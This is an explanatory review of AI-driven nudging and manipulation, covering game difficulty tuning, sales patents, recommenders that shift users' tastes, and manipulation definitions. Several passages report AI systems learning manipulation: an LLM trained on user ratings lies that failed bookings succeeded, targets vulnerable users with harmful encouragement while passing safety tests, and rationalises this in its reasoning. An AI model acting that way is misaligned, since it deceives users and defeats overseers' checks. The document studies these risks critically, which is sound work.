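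The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment on about 330,000 players of a free mobile puzzle game similar to Candy Crush Saga. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) analysed it in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*. The game's maker selected people who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week, which suggested they were losing interest. It randomly assigned about 42 per cent of them to an easier game and kept the rest as a control group.

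Every midnight, the software counted the rounds each person in the first group had played over the previous seven days and set their difficulty for the next day. For those just under the limit, it raised by 20 per cent the chance that pieces of the same colour would appear together. For those who had played five rounds or fewer, it doubled that chance and also made special pieces 45 per cent more likely. Although each player got a personal difficulty, people wrote the rule in advance, so it is a designed sequence and not an AI-arranged nudge.

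On the first day, the easier game raised the share of rounds that players won from 37 to 51 per cent. Players given the easier game played 6.8 rounds instead of 5.6, and 32.2 per cent came back the next day, compared with 29.5 per cent of the held-out group. Over 30 days they played about ten more rounds each, which the researchers describe as a roughly 20 per cent rise in engagement.

In the experiment, making the game easier increased total spending. On the first day, the number of rounds with a real-money purchase rose from 5.7 to 6.9 per 1,000 players. The company had expected an easier game to bring in less money, and its own records showed that players were more likely to spend in a round on harder levels. Players of the easier game did buy fewer aids per round, but they played more rounds. Spending also rose because of the game's "gates", which appear every 20 levels from level 40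 and make players either wait five days or pay about a dollar. Players who had progressed quickly were more willing to pay to get past a gate.

This result shows that a company can earn more by letting players win, at least when they are drifting away. That undermines the simple suspicion that games make levels harder in order to sell help. The researchers measured play and payment, not satisfaction or regret, so the result doesn't show whether those players were better off. It also doesn't cover committed players, whom the company left out of the experiment.

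Other companies use similar data to adjust levels for everyone. The maker of Candy Crush Saga applies a model of progress and quitting across its games, according to mobilegamer.biz's *How King defines a ‘good’ Candy Crush Saga level*. SayGames, another mobile publisher, tests different difficulty curves and looks at failures, quitting, purchases of aids and ad views, according to PocketGamer.biz's *How SayGames uses game analytics to balance difficulty in hybrid puzzle games*. These accounts describe choices about whole levels, so they are not evidence that either company adjusts difficulty for individuals.

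### Offers, odds and prices

A game can also adapt its offers. Its software predicts which players are likely to spend money or quit, then changes an offer's contents, timing or price. Showing a countdown beside the price is a nudge, and so is showing an offer just after a defeat. A personal price is not strictly a nudge, because it changes the player's incentives.

In *Unfair play?*, King, Delfabbro and colleagues (2019) searched for patent documents that mentioned both games and microtransactions, the small purchases players make inside a game. From 429 results, they selected 13 patents and applications from Activision, NetEase, Kabam and Aftershock. Twelve of the 13 described using player data to tailor offers.

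A NetEase document describes software that sorts players by how much they pay, finds non-payers who behave like payers, and makes them offers at the payers' price level. One Kabam patent covers raising the price of a bundle for players who care less about the cost of items they enjoy. Another Kabam document covers mystery boxes, whose contents players discover only after buying. It proposes adjusting each player's odds of getting particular items based on their past spending. In an Activision patent application, players receive personalised messages, including discounts, and those who lose or quit may receive more offers.

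Activision's patent *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games* describes a system that controls opponents, as EOMM does, but to increase sales. It can match a junior player with an expert who uses an item the junior player might want to buy. PC Gamer's *Activision wins patent that uses matchmaking to make you want to buy* notes that the software may first check whether the expert's items are on promotion. After someone buys a weapon, the system can place them in a match where that weapon works especially well, to suggest that it was a good purchase and encourage another. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Activision patent matchmaking system pushing microtransactions* quotes this part of the patent.

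Activision filed for the patent in 2015 and received it in 2017. The company said that a research team independent of its studios had filed the "exploratory patent" and that the system "has not been implemented in-game" (Gwaltney, 2017, *Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking*). GameSpot's *Activision Clarifies Its Patent For Encouraging Microtransactions* reports that Bungie, whose game Destiny Activision then published, also denied using any of the system. These 2017 denials cover only this system, not any other use of player data in sales.

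King and colleagues warn that patents show what companies can do but not what games generally do, and that companies leave many methods unpatented to avoid disclosing them. A collection of patents can therefore include systems that nobody built and miss others that are in use. One unverified account of actual practice comes from an anonymous producer of free games, who said in 2015 that his company identified its most active players and designed items for them, using their Facebook pages to learn details such as the colours of their favourite sports team.

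Personalisation also makes such practices harder for players to discover. When a game is the same for everybody, players can pool their experience and work out how to beat a difficult level. King and colleagues argue that if the software gives each person different prices and odds, players' observations no longer match. In *Predatory monetisation?*, Petrovskaya and Zendle asked 1,104 players about their experiences of how games make money. Such reports can reveal what players find unfair, but a player who sees only one price cannot know that somebody else got a lower one.

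### Who pays

In free games, only a small minority of players buy anything. In the puzzle game that Ascarza and colleagues studied, less than 1 per cent of players who left within 28 days of installing it had spent money, compared with 4.1 per cent of those who stayed longer, counting only their first 28 days. Players who spent money often did so repeatedly and supplied a substantial part of the company's revenue. The others brought in money by watching advertisements, which is one reason the company wanted them to play more rounds.

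Because so few players pay, averages across all players can be misleading. EA found that difficulty adjustment had a neutral effect on revenue, but some people may have spent more and others less. In the puzzle experiment, the long-term rise in spending was strongest among people who had already paid before the game became easier for them. The researchers disguised the amounts to protect the company's figures, so readers cannot tell how much more these people spent or whether they could afford it.

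King and colleagues cite a survey by Australia's online safety regulator in which 34 per cent of people aged 8 to 17 had made an in-game purchase in the previous year. The survey covers all in-game purchases, so it cannot show how many followed a personalised offer. King and colleagues also mention players who spent thousands of dollars, but describe this evidence as anecdotal.

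## How a system learns influence that nobody designed

The game companies' patents describe influence that people designed. A system can also learn to influence users in ways nobody designed, and it needs only an objective, actions that affect users and a record of what users did afterwards. If changing users brings more reward than serving them as they are, training will tend to favour changing them.

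### The user as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose sequences of actions that maximise reward over time. At each step it observes something about its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. The action also changes the environment, which affects the rewards available later. Training favours actions that raise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

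Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step and so on, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A recommender system's environment is the user, including the user's habits, mood, tastes and opinions, just as a box-stacking robot's environment is a room. The system's actions are recommendations, and its rewards are clicks or minutes of use. A recommendation can change the user, who may then click more or less on later recommendations.

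If γ is 0, the system scores each choice only by the immediate response, such as the next click. The contextual bandits at Yahoo and Duolingo worked this way. EA's method for adjusting difficulty instead maximised the total number of rounds a player was expected to play.

Suppose a user clicks on 30 per cent of the documentaries an app shows her and 20 per cent of the quiz clips. Each clip she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by 5 percentage points, up to a limit of 60 per cent. A system that optimises the next click always shows documentaries and gets an average of 3.0 clicks from ten recommendations. A system that maximises total clicks over all ten shows only quiz clips, although its code contains no instruction to make her like them. The first two clips get fewer clicks than documentaries would, but her growing interest brings the average total to 4.2 (0.20 + 0.25 +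 0.30 and so on). Over only four recommendations, clips would bring 1.1 clicks and documentaries 1.2, so the same system would show documentaries and leave her taste unchanged.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use a causal diagram to trace this incentive. One path, the one the designers want, leads from a recommendation to the user's response and then to the reward. Another leads from the recommendation to the user's interests, then to later responses, and then to the reward. The system cannot observe those interests. In their example, two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends were in the pictures. The system has identical records for both. It can still increase its reward by changing people's interests without representing them,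 as long as some sequences of recommendations tend to lead to more clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a system manipulates users' opinions or preferences to increase their later engagement. In their account, tampering is learnable if the system could gain by changing a user's interests, but a system exploits it only if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on interests. A system can meet the first condition without the second, because training may never find the sequence of recommendations that produces the gain.

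Removing the incentive to change users' interests is difficult. A designer could withhold the record of past clicks, but the system could not learn which recommendations succeed without it. A designer could also reward the system according to a model of the user's original interests, so that changing those interests would not increase the reward. But if the user became interested in politics independently, the system would keep making recommendations based on their old interests.

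### Tactics that worked on people

An incentive to influence people can cause harm only if training can find a way to influence them. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether it could, using three laboratory games.

In the first game, participants chose between two squares on a screen 100 times. After each choice, a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a cent. Before each choice, a computer agent decided whether the left square, the right square, both or neither would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side. Its goal was to get participants to choose one side, the target, as often as possible.

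Training the agent on people would have taken far too many games, so the researchers started with data from 484 people who had played without such an agent. They trained a neural network on this data to predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. The agent then practised against the network, earning a point whenever the network chose the target. Finally, the agent played against 157 new people, while the network tracked each person's choices and gave the agent a summary of them.

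These people chose the target on 70 per cent of trials. The researchers compared this with the 50 per cent one might naively expect from equal numbers of rewards, not with a control group. The agent did slightly better against the artificial player, at 76 per cent.

The researchers had to run simulations to work out how the agent steered people towards the target option. It tended to put rewards on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and on the other option when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Each option had 25 rewards, but people missed many of those on the other option.

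In one simulated game, the agent began with an unbroken run of rewards on the target. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, the agent used up the other side's rewards on trials where the player would not see them, and gave out the target's rewards more sparingly to save some for later. When the player strayed, the agent briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated player tended to alternate between the sides. After trying the other side and getting nothing, this player usually returned to the target on the next trial, so the agent placed the other side's reward on that trial.

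These tactics depended on human habits. The researchers trained a second agent against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring. That agent got the algorithm to choose the target on 73 per cent of trials, but got the artificial human player to choose it on only 58 per cent. The agent trained on human data succeeded on only 55 per cent of trials against the algorithm.

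The second game measured attention. In each of 350 trials, participants saw a shape and had to press the space bar unless it was a rare shape, which appeared in 10 per cent of trials. The agent controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it received no information about how the person was doing. It spread them over the session but put more towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The 139 people who played this version made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came at random. The agent used the same approach for everybody, so this was not a personalised nudge, but the result shows that timing alone can change behaviour.

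The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could pass some to the agent. The experimenters tripled the amount passed on, and the agent returned none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the tripled amount. Two versions of the agent used the same method and differed only in their objective. One aimed to earn as much as possible, and it exploited people by repaying generously at first, then cutting its repayments sharply and returning nothing in the last round. The other aimed to make the two players' earnings equal. It also built trust early, but then used repayments to even out the totals, and it left a smaller gap between the players than random repayments did.

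Schmauder, Karpus and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Nudging*, link the tactics in the first game to the primacy effect, people's tendency to stick with first impressions. Nobody had programmed this effect into the agent. They warn that such a system could also exploit a bias that psychologists have not yet documented, in which case no existing theory would explain why the nudge works or predict its side effects.

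A platform could use the same method. It already has the behavioural records needed to build artificial users, and it can test any number of tactics on them without annoying customers. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. Participants had no reason to prefer one square to another and were playing for cents, so the 70 per cent figure is weak evidence about choices people care about. The researchers also chose the target, and the agent worked out only the tactics. In the trust game, the repayments changed participants' financial incentives, so they went beyond nudging in the strict sense.

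### An objective that rewards bad advice

A harmless-sounding objective can also favour manipulation. A company might tell an automated adviser to attract and keep clients, assuming that people stay with an adviser who gives good advice. Schmauder and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when there is one adviser, but can fail when two compete.

*Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) reports a study that used a betting game. In each round, a client chooses one of two advisers, who both see the same evidence about whether a lottery will come up black or white. The client bets as the chosen adviser recommends, but also sees the other's recommendation. An ignored adviser who gives the same honest advice as the favourite gives the client no reason to switch, but one who contradicts the favourite will sometimes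 be right by luck.

The researchers modelled how clients judge advisers with a formula. Each adviser has a weight w, which represents the client's trust, and the two weights add up to 1. After a round in which the advice differed, adviser 1's new weight is

w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

where c is the probability that each adviser had given to the colour that won. Suppose the favourite has a weight of 0.8 and the ignored adviser 0.2, with one choice of adviser left. The evidence gives black a probability of 5/9, and the favourite reports this truthfully. If the ignored adviser reports the same, the weights stay as they are. If he instead declares that white is certain and white wins, his weight rises to 0.2 / (0.8 × (4/9)² + 0.2), or about 0.56, and the client switches to him. White wins four times in nine. Lying therefore gives him a 44 per cent chance of winning the client, while honesty gives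 him none.

Kurvers and colleagues then tested a milder version of this strategy on 802 people in seven studies. One adviser was always honest. The other was honest when chosen, but when ignored and faced with weak evidence, it contradicted that evidence with moderate confidence. It was never more accurate than the honest adviser. Over 20 rounds with weak evidence, participants increasingly chose the strategic adviser in every study, although in one the trend was not statistically significant. The advantage shrank when the evidence was stronger. Participants were most likely to switch after losing a bet in a round where the ignored adviser had recommended the opposite. This fits outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what anyone could have known at the time.

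The experimenters programmed the dishonest adviser, so these studies show that the tactic works on people but not whether an AI system would discover it. Moll, Karpus and Bahrami (2023) studied that question in *Do Artificial Agents Reproduce Human Strategies in the Advisers' Game?*, training Q-learning advisers against simple rules and against copies of themselves. Schmauder and colleagues report that AI advisers did learn dishonest tactics, but with simulated clients. None of these experiments trained an adviser and then tested it on people.

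Many companies judge the quality of their deployed systems by continued use, which they treat as a sign that users are getting what they want. But where several services compete and luck affects results, as with share tips or match predictions, some users may switch to a service because it confidently gave a different recommendation on a day when its rival was wrong. Such switching is easier in the game than it would often be in reality, because clients see both recommendations side by side and have no other information.

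### Recommenders that change tastes

Researchers have mostly studied the same problem in recommender systems by simulation, partly because manipulating real users would be unethical. Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small example with news articles from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user received 30 recommendations, and the system earned a point for every click. They trained a Q-learning recommender on five invented users. One, the "strong left" user, had a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other.

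The researchers also made the users susceptible to polarisation. When a user on one side saw an article from the opposing side, the chance of clicking on articles from their own side rose, up to a maximum of 75 per cent. The researchers based this on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised, but acknowledge that they greatly simplified the effect.

The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles to find out what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, even though they seldom clicked on these. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The centrist user could not be polarised this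 way and got centrist articles.

The system can gain clicks overall by giving some up early, as the example of the "strong left" user shows. Showing this user seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks. If that raised the user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40 per cent to the maximum of 75, the last 15 recommendations would bring about five extra clicks.

The recommender used the same strategy on new simulated users, and it learned roughly the same strategy each time the researchers retrained it. But a much cruder method received similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations, then kept to whichever had done best. Training repeatedly led to tampering, although it was not necessary for a good score in this example. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can discover a weakness in users that its designers gave it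 no information about. Because the researchers built this weakness into the simulated users, the result is not evidence that real readers have it to the same degree.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to measure and limit such changes. An induced preference shift is a change in what a user wants that results from the system's own choices. To calculate one, they write a user's tastes at time t as uₜ and an item as xₜ, both lists of numbers like those in the cooking and football example, and use the match score, xₜ·uₜ, as the measure of engagement. They then ask how engaging the same items would have been if the user's tastes had developed in a way that seems safe:

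D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

The symbol Σ means the sum over time, and E means the average over possible outcomes. Suppose that after months of recommendations, the tastes of the user who preferred cooking have moved from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.9). A football video at (0.1, 0.9) now scores 0.83, but would have scored 0.17 with her original tastes. If those tastes are the safe comparison, this video adds 0.66 to D. A large D means that the system is succeeding because it has changed the user's tastes.

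Carroll and colleagues use two safe comparisons. One is the user's tastes at the start, u₀. The other is how the user's tastes would have developed with randomly chosen recommendations, uₜʳᵃⁿᵈ, which they use as a rough substitute for having no recommender at all. Instead of rewarding only engagement, they train the system to maximise

xₜ·uₜ + ν₁(xₜ·u₀) + ν₂(xₜ·uₜʳᵃⁿᵈ)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. In the experiments, all three terms had equal weight, so an item scored well only if it would also have suited the user without the system's influence.

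The researchers tested this on simulated users who partly adapted their tastes to what they expected the system to offer. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The table gives average totals per user for a next-click system and for one that maximised engagement over the whole session.

| System | Engagement | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations | Sum |
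|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next click | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Whole session | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next click, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Whole session, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The system that planned ahead got 31 per cent more engagement than the next-click system. It did this by shifting users' tastes towards one spot, until they chose items that would have had no value to them at the start. The next-click system did not sacrifice clicks now for clicks later, but its recommendations still shifted tastes in the same direction, only less strongly. Making a recommender short-sighted therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

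The penalty kept users much closer to both comparisons. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 per cent, which put the system below the ordinary next-click version, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company whose income depends on engagement would have a strong reason not to adopt the penalty.

These figures assume that the researchers know exactly how tastes change, which no company does. The researchers repeated the test with a model that had learned about users only from their past choices. When the recommender was trained on this model, the penalty raised the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. The model ranked the two versions correctly but estimated the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than double its true score. A company relying on such a model could therefore pick the better system and still underestimate the harm done by the worse one.

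The choice of safe comparison is also open to dispute. People's tastes change all the time, often for the better, and a comparison with their initial tastes would penalise a recommender for introducing someone to jazz. Random recommendations allow some change, but few people would consider them a natural way to discover music. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar comparison with a baseline system, but instead of applying a penalty, it limits the change at any single step and the total change over a period. Where nobody can observe preferences, the method compares what people would choose in a fixed situation. Choosing the baseline still requires judgement, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the choice depends on a person's culture and stage of development.

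Simulated users may also be too passive. In the experiments by Kasirzadeh and Evans and by Carroll and colleagues, users react to what they see but do not respond to unwelcome influence by leaving. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) examines the difference mathematically, with opinions on an issue running from −1, against, to +1, in favour. A user who starts at x₀ and always clicks on recommendations with opinion u₀ ends up at

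ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀

where η is the pull of the original opinion. If η is 0.25, a user who starts at −1 and sees only articles at +1 ends at +0.5. But a user who gradually cuts down on the platform drifts back to −1. This too is a model, and it depends on users actually cutting down. It does suggest that simulations with passive users can overstate lasting changes of opinion, and that influence will last longest among people who find it hard to leave.

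### Language models trained on approval

A chatbot can influence its users much more flexibly than a ranked list can, because it writes its own messages. Companies often train chatbots on ratings from paid reviewers, but ratings from users cost nothing and reflect what customers like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a model learns from user ratings. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, talk to simulated users who gave its responses a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process until its ratings stopped improving.

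The experiments used four settings. In the first, people asked for help with a problem such as the temptation to take drugs, and approved of responses that encouraged them to give in, so the model learned to do that. In the second, people asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without their knowledge. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. In the third, people were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the risks. In the fourth, people asked political questions, and it learned to agree with even their most extreme views. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

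The researchers first assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour. This is particularly unrealistic for people seeking help, many of whom value hard truths. They therefore repeated the help-seeking experiment with mostly sensible users and a minority who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when the minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to identify its members from their background and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

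A system can learn to treat users differently because doing so gets more approval. If 20 of 1,000 users reward encouragement and 980 reward good advice, encouraging everyone gets 20 thumbs up, advising everyone well gets 980, and treating the two groups differently gets all 1,000. The researchers first described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when they left these traits out, because any clue that separated the groups was enough.

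This differs from the gradual change of tastes in the recommender simulations. In the setting with people seeking help, each conversation ended after one response, so the model could not benefit later from changing a user. It only had to learn which users would approve of bad advice. Optimising just the next response therefore does not prevent this kind of exploitation. In the setting with risky decisions, conversations had two turns, and the model did benefit from influencing what people did between them. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, harm did not increase much, but training was unstable, so this does not establish that longer planning is safe.

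Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. First, they mixed in examples of safe behaviour, making up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Second, they used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage people from booking, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also missed the targeted behaviour. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the original model.

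The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers let it reason before responding, this reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

Other language models simulated all the users and supplied their ratings, following the researchers' instructions. The experiment thus shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify exploitable people if they exist and their messages reveal that they are exploitable, but not how common they are. The setting with risky decisions is the least realistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and then rated the chatbot more highly. The researchers call this setting unrealistic.

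### Live systems since 2025

Researchers have since trained a chatbot on approval from real users, not just simulated ones. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how they collected "Love" reactions from people using the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a model to predict the chance of a Love reaction from up to ten turns of conversation, then used its predictions as one of three rewards for training a chatbot. The other two measured helpfulness, as judged by expert reviewers, and safety. Users seldom reacted with Love when the chatbot refused a request, so the Love reward sometimes penalised correct refusals. Williams and colleagues had built a similar gap between approval and good behaviour into their simulated users.

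Users can also exploit this form of training. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback, from people with no special access, can cause a model to give false information to everyone. One group of users can therefore influence another through the model, without the developer having chosen this. The paper also notes that OpenAI had drawn attention to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, as a risk of learning from user feedback.

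Experiments with real people have become more realistic too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers conversations about public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India, and attaches real stakes to some decisions. It separates how often a model uses manipulative techniques from whether those techniques change what people believe and do. The distinction matters because the techniques may fail, and a model may change a decision without any obvious trick. Unlike the simulated studies, these experiments don't have to assume how people respond. But they evaluate a model's behaviour without tracing it back to training on user feedback.

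The main evidence missing for recommender systems is that live platforms benefit from changing users over time. Reinforcement learning does work on such platforms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews a live video recommender in which one change to the training method raised watch time by 0.85 per cent. An earlier change had nearly tripled how often the system recommended videos from outside the usual top ranks. The system's designers started from the idea that recommendations change users over time, but their tests did not isolate that effect. The extra watch time could have come simply from offering people a better selection of videos.

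## What changes when no person designed the nudge

In the phone puzzle game, the streak message and the narrow defeats both keep players from leaving, but nobody designed the defeats to do so. The table compares clear cases of designed and self-generated nudges.

| | Designed by a person | Self-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend the influence? | Yes | People intended the result, such as longer play, but not the means |
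| Can anyone say why it works? | Usually the designer has a theory, which may be wrong | Often not, because the system relies on correlations |
| Is it the same for everyone? | Usually, or it varies by a written rule | It can differ for each user |
| Does it stay still long enough to inspect? | Yes, until somebody changes it | It can change after every response |
| Who answers for it? | The designer and the designer's employer | Disputed |

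Many real nudges fall somewhere in between. The text messages about financial aid followed written rules but varied from student to student. Designers also often change their own work. Yeung notes that in the mid-2010s, Facebook typically changed its feed algorithm two or three times a week.

Nudges are hardest to inspect when they vary between people and keep changing. An inspector will find the same default on a pension form today or next month, but can't examine a nudge that one player saw once unless the company logged it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a warning that companies which target individuals at particular moments may create too many versions to monitor, or to recover later. Better records would help, but would not settle whether anyone must be able to explain a nudge, who is responsible for it, or whether it can be manipulative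 if nobody intended it.

### Nudges that work for unknown reasons

A designer who starts from a theory of human judgement can look to that theory for a cause when a nudge goes wrong. Schmauder and colleagues illustrate this with a default that signed people up to a green electricity supplier when they moved home. The default worked, but people who stayed with the green supplier were on average poorer than those who switched to a cheaper one, so poorer households were paying more to tackle climate change.

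The right remedy depends on why the default worked. If people took it as a recommendation, officials should find out why richer households ignored it. If people stuck with it because they had more urgent things to think about, officials might do better to drop the default and give people time to choose.

Schmauder and colleagues compare this with a dispute about economic theories. Milton Friedman argued that a theory is good if its predictions are accurate, however unrealistic its assumptions. Daniel Hausman replied that someone buying a used car should look under the hood as well as take a test drive, because the car will have to run in other conditions. Likewise, a nudge that succeeds in a trial may fail with new users or have a side effect. A company that doesn't know how the nudge works can then only withdraw it or add another nudge to counteract it. Schmauder and colleagues therefore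 want psychologists and cognitive scientists to help engineers develop and monitor such systems, and suggest that governments could require companies to consult them.

The green default is a weaker example than it looks, because people designed it and there were still at least two explanations for its effect, even though defaults are among the most studied nudges. A designer's theory supplies possible explanations to test, so a designed nudge has some advantage over a self-generated one, but the difference is one of degree. Some problems can also be fixed without an explanation. For example, the game company could stop giving late-night players narrow defeats without knowing why those defeats work.

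However, withdrawing a nudge is less effective if the system keeps learning. When Williams and colleagues filtered out a chatbot's lies about successful bookings, the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead. A company that removes one nudge but keeps the objective may get another that exploits the same weakness. Knowing what that weakness is would help engineers recognise the replacement.

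When no person designed a nudge, psychologists can help work out which bias it exploits, but they may not find the answer in time. They can recognise a documented bias fairly easily, but an undocumented one would require new experiments, and the system may have changed its approach before these are finished. Schmauder and colleagues say that monitoring should cover biases not yet known to science, but they don't describe how to find them.

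### Whether AI only selects

In *The autonomous choice architect*, Mills and Sætra (2022) argue that people remain responsible even when nobody can explain a nudge. They start from the idea that a choice architect makes selections. Someone setting a default selects one option from a list, and may first have chosen to use a default rather than another technique, such as telling people what their neighbours do. Software can make such selections faster and with more data, so it can do a choice architect's job.

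Some philosophers believe this creates a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns by trial and error, nobody can fully predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to blame anyone for the result. Mills and Sætra reply with the example of a restaurant. At first, a manager arranges a printed menu to increase profits. Later, an app switches between two menus at five o'clock. Finally, a learning system with data on each customer gives everyone a personal menu, and nobody can explain why a customer got the one they did.

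The manager is as responsible for the automatic switch as for the printed menu. Mills and Sætra argue that the learning system doesn't change this, because people still control it by writing the program, deciding where to use it, setting its objective, choosing which parts of the menu it can alter, and shaping the data it learns from.

The claim that AI only selects nudges is less secure. Mills and Sætra limit it to known techniques, and say that inventing nudges was still a human activity when they wrote. This fits a system that picks from forty prepared messages, but not the agent in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment, which steered people towards one of two squares without being given a list of tactics. No person had devised the reward placements it used, although it could be said to have selected them from the roughly 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible ways of placing 25 rewards on each side over 100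 trials.

Generated text raises the same difficulty. A language model selects each word from a fixed vocabulary, but so does a novelist, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible strings of ten words. Kuaishou's notification writer is closer to what Mills and Sætra had in mind, because the company's staff chose the styles it writes in. The chatbot that learned which users would welcome harmful encouragement is much further from it. The claim is false of such systems if "selecting" means choosing among techniques that people devised. If "selecting" covers every possible combination of words or rewards, the claim is true but does not show who devised the influence.

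The conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on this claim, because none of the five kinds of control requires a person to have devised the nudge. A game company exercises all five when it tells a system to maximise playing time, lets it vary the difficulty and music, and releases it to late-night players. Carroll and colleagues also hold designers responsible for making systems safe, although their paper is about manipulation that designers did not intend.

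The company's responsibility does change. It can read and approve each message in a fixed stock, but when the system finds its own nudges, the company is responsible for starting a search whose results it could not list in advance. An individual engineer may have been unable to foresee the narrow defeats. But experiments have now shown that systems can learn to exploit human weaknesses, so a company can foresee that a system rewarded for playing time may find some way to do so.

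Mills and Sætra acknowledge that responsibility still becomes less clear when many people are involved. One company might train a language model, another set its objective, and a third choose who sees its messages. They suggest that anyone deploying such a system should ask whether they could predict and explain how it would nudge a randomly chosen user, and whether that user could realistically choose differently. Deployers should also ask what recourse the user has, and whether they themselves accept responsibility for what the system does. A company whose system generates its own nudges often couldn't explain how it would nudge a given user, but Mills and Sætra would still hold the company responsible.

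They also reject the excuse that users can always ignore a nudge, because some systems answer every refusal with a new one.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

Calling a nudge manipulative is a more serious charge than saying somebody is responsible for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts often define manipulation as influencing people towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that lead people to endorse their new beliefs. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), how this applies when the manipulator is an AI system remains an open question.

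*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), an influential paper, defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Such manipulation can cost people money, but Susser and his colleagues consider the damage to their autonomy more serious. People who don't know what is influencing them cannot weigh it up or resist it.

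Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which Carroll and colleagues quote, also requires intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. On these definitions, the narrow defeats are not manipulation, because nobody decided to use them. A player who found out about them might still feel just as manipulated as if somebody had decided to use them.

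*(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) argues that manipulation need not be hidden. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but begins to doubt her decision. Klenk considers this manipulation. He also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim noticed. Governments might then conclude that they should teach users to be more alert, when they ought to restrain the companies.

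Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. This definition fits self-generated nudges well. The game company wants people to play longer and accepts any method that works, so it can be manipulative without knowing which method is used.

The definition is very broad, however. It covers parents who get small children to behave without giving reasons, and officials who choose a default only because defaults work. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. A regulator using his definition would need another test to decide which cases to stop.

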